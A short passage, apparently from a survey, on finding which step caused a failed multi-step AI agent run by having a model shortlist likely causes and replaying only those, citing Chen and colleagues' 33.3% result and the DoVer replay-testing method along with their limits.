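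Having a model shortlist the likely causes and replaying only those takes less compute than replaying every step. Chen and colleagues reached their 33.3% this way, identifying the correct step in about seven more of the 220 runs than they did by reading the full records alone. The survey by Qi and colleagues describes a similar method, DoVer, which treats any cause found in a log as a guess until an intervention and a replay have tested it. Neither method can confirm a cause that is missing from the shortlist, and a shortlist of single steps will miss failures that only a pair of repairs can prevent.
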